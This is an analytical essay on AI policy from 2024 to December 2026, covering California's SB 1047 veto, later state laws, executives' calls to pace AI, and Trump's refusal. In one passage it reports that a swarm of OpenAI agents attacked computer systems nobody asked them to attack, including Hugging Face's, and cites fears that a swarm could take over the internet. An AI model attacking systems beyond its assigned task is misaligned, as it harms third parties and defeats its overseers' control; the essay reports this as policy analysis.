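In 2024 most large AI companies opposed a California safety bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies asked for slower development, and President Trump refused. Both times, opponents of limits cited competition, but not all of them denied that AI was dangerous.

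### California's SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

On 15 August 2024, Zoe Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress told Newsom they would support a veto. They objected that the bill focused on "hypothetical" existential risks and neglected demonstrated harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. They saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. They also warned that developers might leave California and the country might become less competitive.

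One of Mobil's 1997 advertorials had similarly combined doubt about climate change with warnings of economic harm. But the eight Democrats had better grounds for doubt, since no AI system had caused a catastrophe by 2024. They also wanted action on other harms from AI.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should set such rules because they affected competitiveness and national security. Elon Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic thought that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

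Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill applied only to the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier that month he had publicly worried about the bill's "chilling effect". His veto message did not mention China. In terms of the decision rule, Newsom accepted that the damage *B* could be large, but thought this bill had too small a chance *p* of averting it to justify the cost.

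### The laws that passed

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. It has no audit or shutdown requirement. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents.

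Newsom thus rejected an expensive policy and later accepted a cheaper one aimed at the same danger, as the decision rule predicts when *p* is uncertain. But the evidence had also changed, because the expert report he requested had recommended incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In July 2026 Illinois went further and required annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

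In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. He argued that American companies had to be free of burdensome regulation to win the AI race.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

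The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI progress (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They worried that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control it.

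They also acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had already discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials. The administration had therefore heard the case for a slowdown from a leading company well before September.

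### What the executives asked for

In January 2026 Amodei called AI an existential risk, but he made the futility argument against a slowdown. He thought it was impossible because autocracies would continue if democracies slowed. On 12 September he changed his position and called for a slowdown, as Puel (2026) pointed out in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*.

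Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and proposed three steps:

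1. Each company gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

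He added that pacing "does not mean halting" the training of models.

Altman agreed. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for government help with international coordination, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated that they agreed.

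Amodei still worried about China. He wanted to preserve the American lead and called for stricter controls on chip exports. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

The smaller the American lead, the sooner a slowdown could end it. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available models. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies kept theirs, the gap would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after six months. The slowdown would by then have gained only three months for safety research. The real lead may be longer, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released. Chinese companies might also slow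 down if they had fewer American chips and could not copy American models. But on these figures, officials had some reason to worry about losing the lead.

### Trump's answer

Trump first responded during a trip to Ireland. "We're leading China in AI," he said, adding that he wanted to keep it that way and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 14 September he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He suggested that the people asking for limits on AI had also warned about climate change, which he called a hoax too. He said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it.

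He denied the risk from AI and cited the race with China on the same day. In his 2001 letter, President Bush had kept doubt about climate science largely separate from his objections to the Kyoto Protocol.

Trump compared AI safety fears to climate change, but also to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, according to Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026). Thirty years of argument over climate science may have made it easier to dismiss AI researchers as alarmists, but Trump calls so many things hoaxes that the comparison with climate change is weak evidence of this.

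His administration had also treated some of the risk as real. In June 2026 it used export controls to ban Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks, because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. It made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 for similar reasons. Trump boasted that he had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He seems to have accepted that people could misuse AI, while denying that AI could escape human control.

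"Whoever wins AI, wins" also assumes either that the winner can probably control what it builds or that a Chinese victory would be even worse than the risk of losing control. Under the decision rule, a state should refuse restraint even at a high *p* if the loss *L* from coming second is enormous, but winning the race is worth little to a country that then loses control of its AI.

### Johnson and Bessent

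House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on AI without calling the danger a hoax. On 13 September he told CNN that AI companies should meet with Congress to "figure out what the right balance is", but that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Two days later he said that losing the edge to China would have "serious national security implications for every American family", as quoted in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He also rejected the idea of an international agency to regulate AI.

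Johnson was arguing against a policy stricter than Amodei's, although some members of Congress did want a ban. He said that companies "can self-regulate" and should slow down if they wanted to. Self-regulation leaves the free-riding problem unsolved. Companies could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

Subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

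Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI companies should be accountable for what they create, but it was important to stay ahead of China. This paraphrases a Reuters report in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), so his exact words might have been more or less cautious.

### Democrats and other Republicans

Democrats mostly wanted stronger action. House Democrats met privately to discuss AI, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia campaigned for sweeping measures, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, arranged a briefing for his colleagues. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia thought Congress never acted until it had "a holy heck moment".

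In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Reason criticized the bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The Democrats who opposed SB 1047 in 2024 objected to a much milder bill.

Some Republicans also disagreed with Trump. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Trump's ally Steve Bannon was due to speak at the same AI conference as Sanders. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, wanted "guardrails" to protect children, workers and national security, while "making sure China doesn't win the AI race". She treated the race as a constraint on regulation rather than a reason to avoid it. Senator Rick Scott of Florida doubted that Congress could pass anything, since it couldn't pass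 a budget.

### Reactions in China

Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would not stand in the way of AI, but did not say where Xi had announced this. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to the slowdown debate by warning that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI.

Chinese commentators saw the arguments on both sides of the American debate as attempts to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the state-run *Global Times* that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Qi also said Amodei's essay was meant to protect the US lead. The newspaper has an interest in presenting American policy this way, but Amodei's proposal did combine cooperation with stricter export controls. The Chinese government would have reason to reject limits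 that left it permanently behind, even if it took the danger seriously.

### Denial, race or futility?

The table classifies what each person said publicly, which may differ from what they believed.

| Speaker | Position on risk and restraint |
|---|---|
| Lofgren and seven other Democrats, 2024 | Doubted catastrophic risk, accepted other harms, and warned about competitiveness |
| Newsom, 2024 | Accepted the risk but thought the bill was the wrong remedy |
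| Amodei, January 2026 | Accepted the risk but said restraint would be futile |
| Trump in Ireland, September 2026 | Put the race first |
| Trump's posts, September 2026 | Denied the risk of AI takeover and also appealed to the race |
| Johnson, September 2026 | Seemed to accept some risk but put the race first |
| Bessent, September 2026 | Seemed to accept some risk but put the race first |
| Kremer, September 2026 | Accepted risks and wanted both safeguards and the lead |
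| Scott, September 2026 | Neither denied the risk nor cited the race, but thought Congress would fail to act |

Among these statements, Amodei's from January is the clearest futility argument. Johnson's argument is similar but distinct. American restraint has little chance of averting a catastrophe that China would cause anyway, which lowers *p*. If China would gain power while the United States held back, *L* rises. A verified agreement with China would weaken both arguments.

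### From the accord to December

On 29 September Trump and six large technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, but the accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

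The United States also took steps towards an AI incident hotline with China around the time of Xi's state visit that month. But Trump rejected calls for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The hotline might help contain an accident, but it would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

The refusal was therefore only partial. Amodei had asked for outside evaluators, and he wrote in November that the accord recommended similar steps. But he did not get a binding limit on the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. He still thought a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

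Lawmakers behind state AI laws instead urged the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). Congress had not passed his bill.

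### Was industry denial necessary?

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported a slowdown, and the government still refused to require one. So neither the companies building the most advanced AI nor Johnson and Bessent had to deny the danger for the competitiveness argument to prevail. Doubt may still have mattered, because people outside those companies expressed plenty of it.

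Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the risks of AI overblown. On 14 September Trump phoned him during a live interview, and they agreed that there was too much alarm. AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips if they slowed down. David Sacks, an investor who has shaped much of Trump's AI policy, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop". According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Trump appears to be adding his own grievances to a story his Silicon Valley allies already believed.

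Nvidia may have a role like that of coal companies in climate politics, since its sales depend on an activity that others want to limit. But Huang's financial interest does not make his doubt insincere, and no document like Exxon's memos has surfaced to show that he privately believes otherwise. Trump had opposed regulation since January 2025, when he revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight, so Huang and Sacks may have given him reasons for a policy he already preferred.

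Officials may also have disbelieved the companies because they distrusted the companies' motives. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", which means using rules to protect an established company from newer rivals. He added that a damaging cyberattack could expose AI companies to huge lawsuits. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He treated this potential harm to the companies as a reason for suspicion, although a warning is normally more credible if it harms the person who gives it.

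Distrust of AI companies can leave an official almost unmoved by their warnings. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that companies would warn of a real danger 90% of the time. If the official thinks companies would give the same warning only 30% of the time when there was no danger, hearing it should raise the estimate to about 43%. If the official thinks self-interest would lead companies to warn 80% of the time even if there was no danger, the estimate should rise only to about 22%.

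But distrust of AI companies is not in itself a reason to refuse limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was also suspicious of Amodei, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He still thought an unregulated race would probably lead to the worst outcomes, and objected to letting the industry police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but still proposed a way to hold safety talks. Sacks and Johnson wanted to leave the decision to the companies, which makes little sense if the companies can't be trusted.
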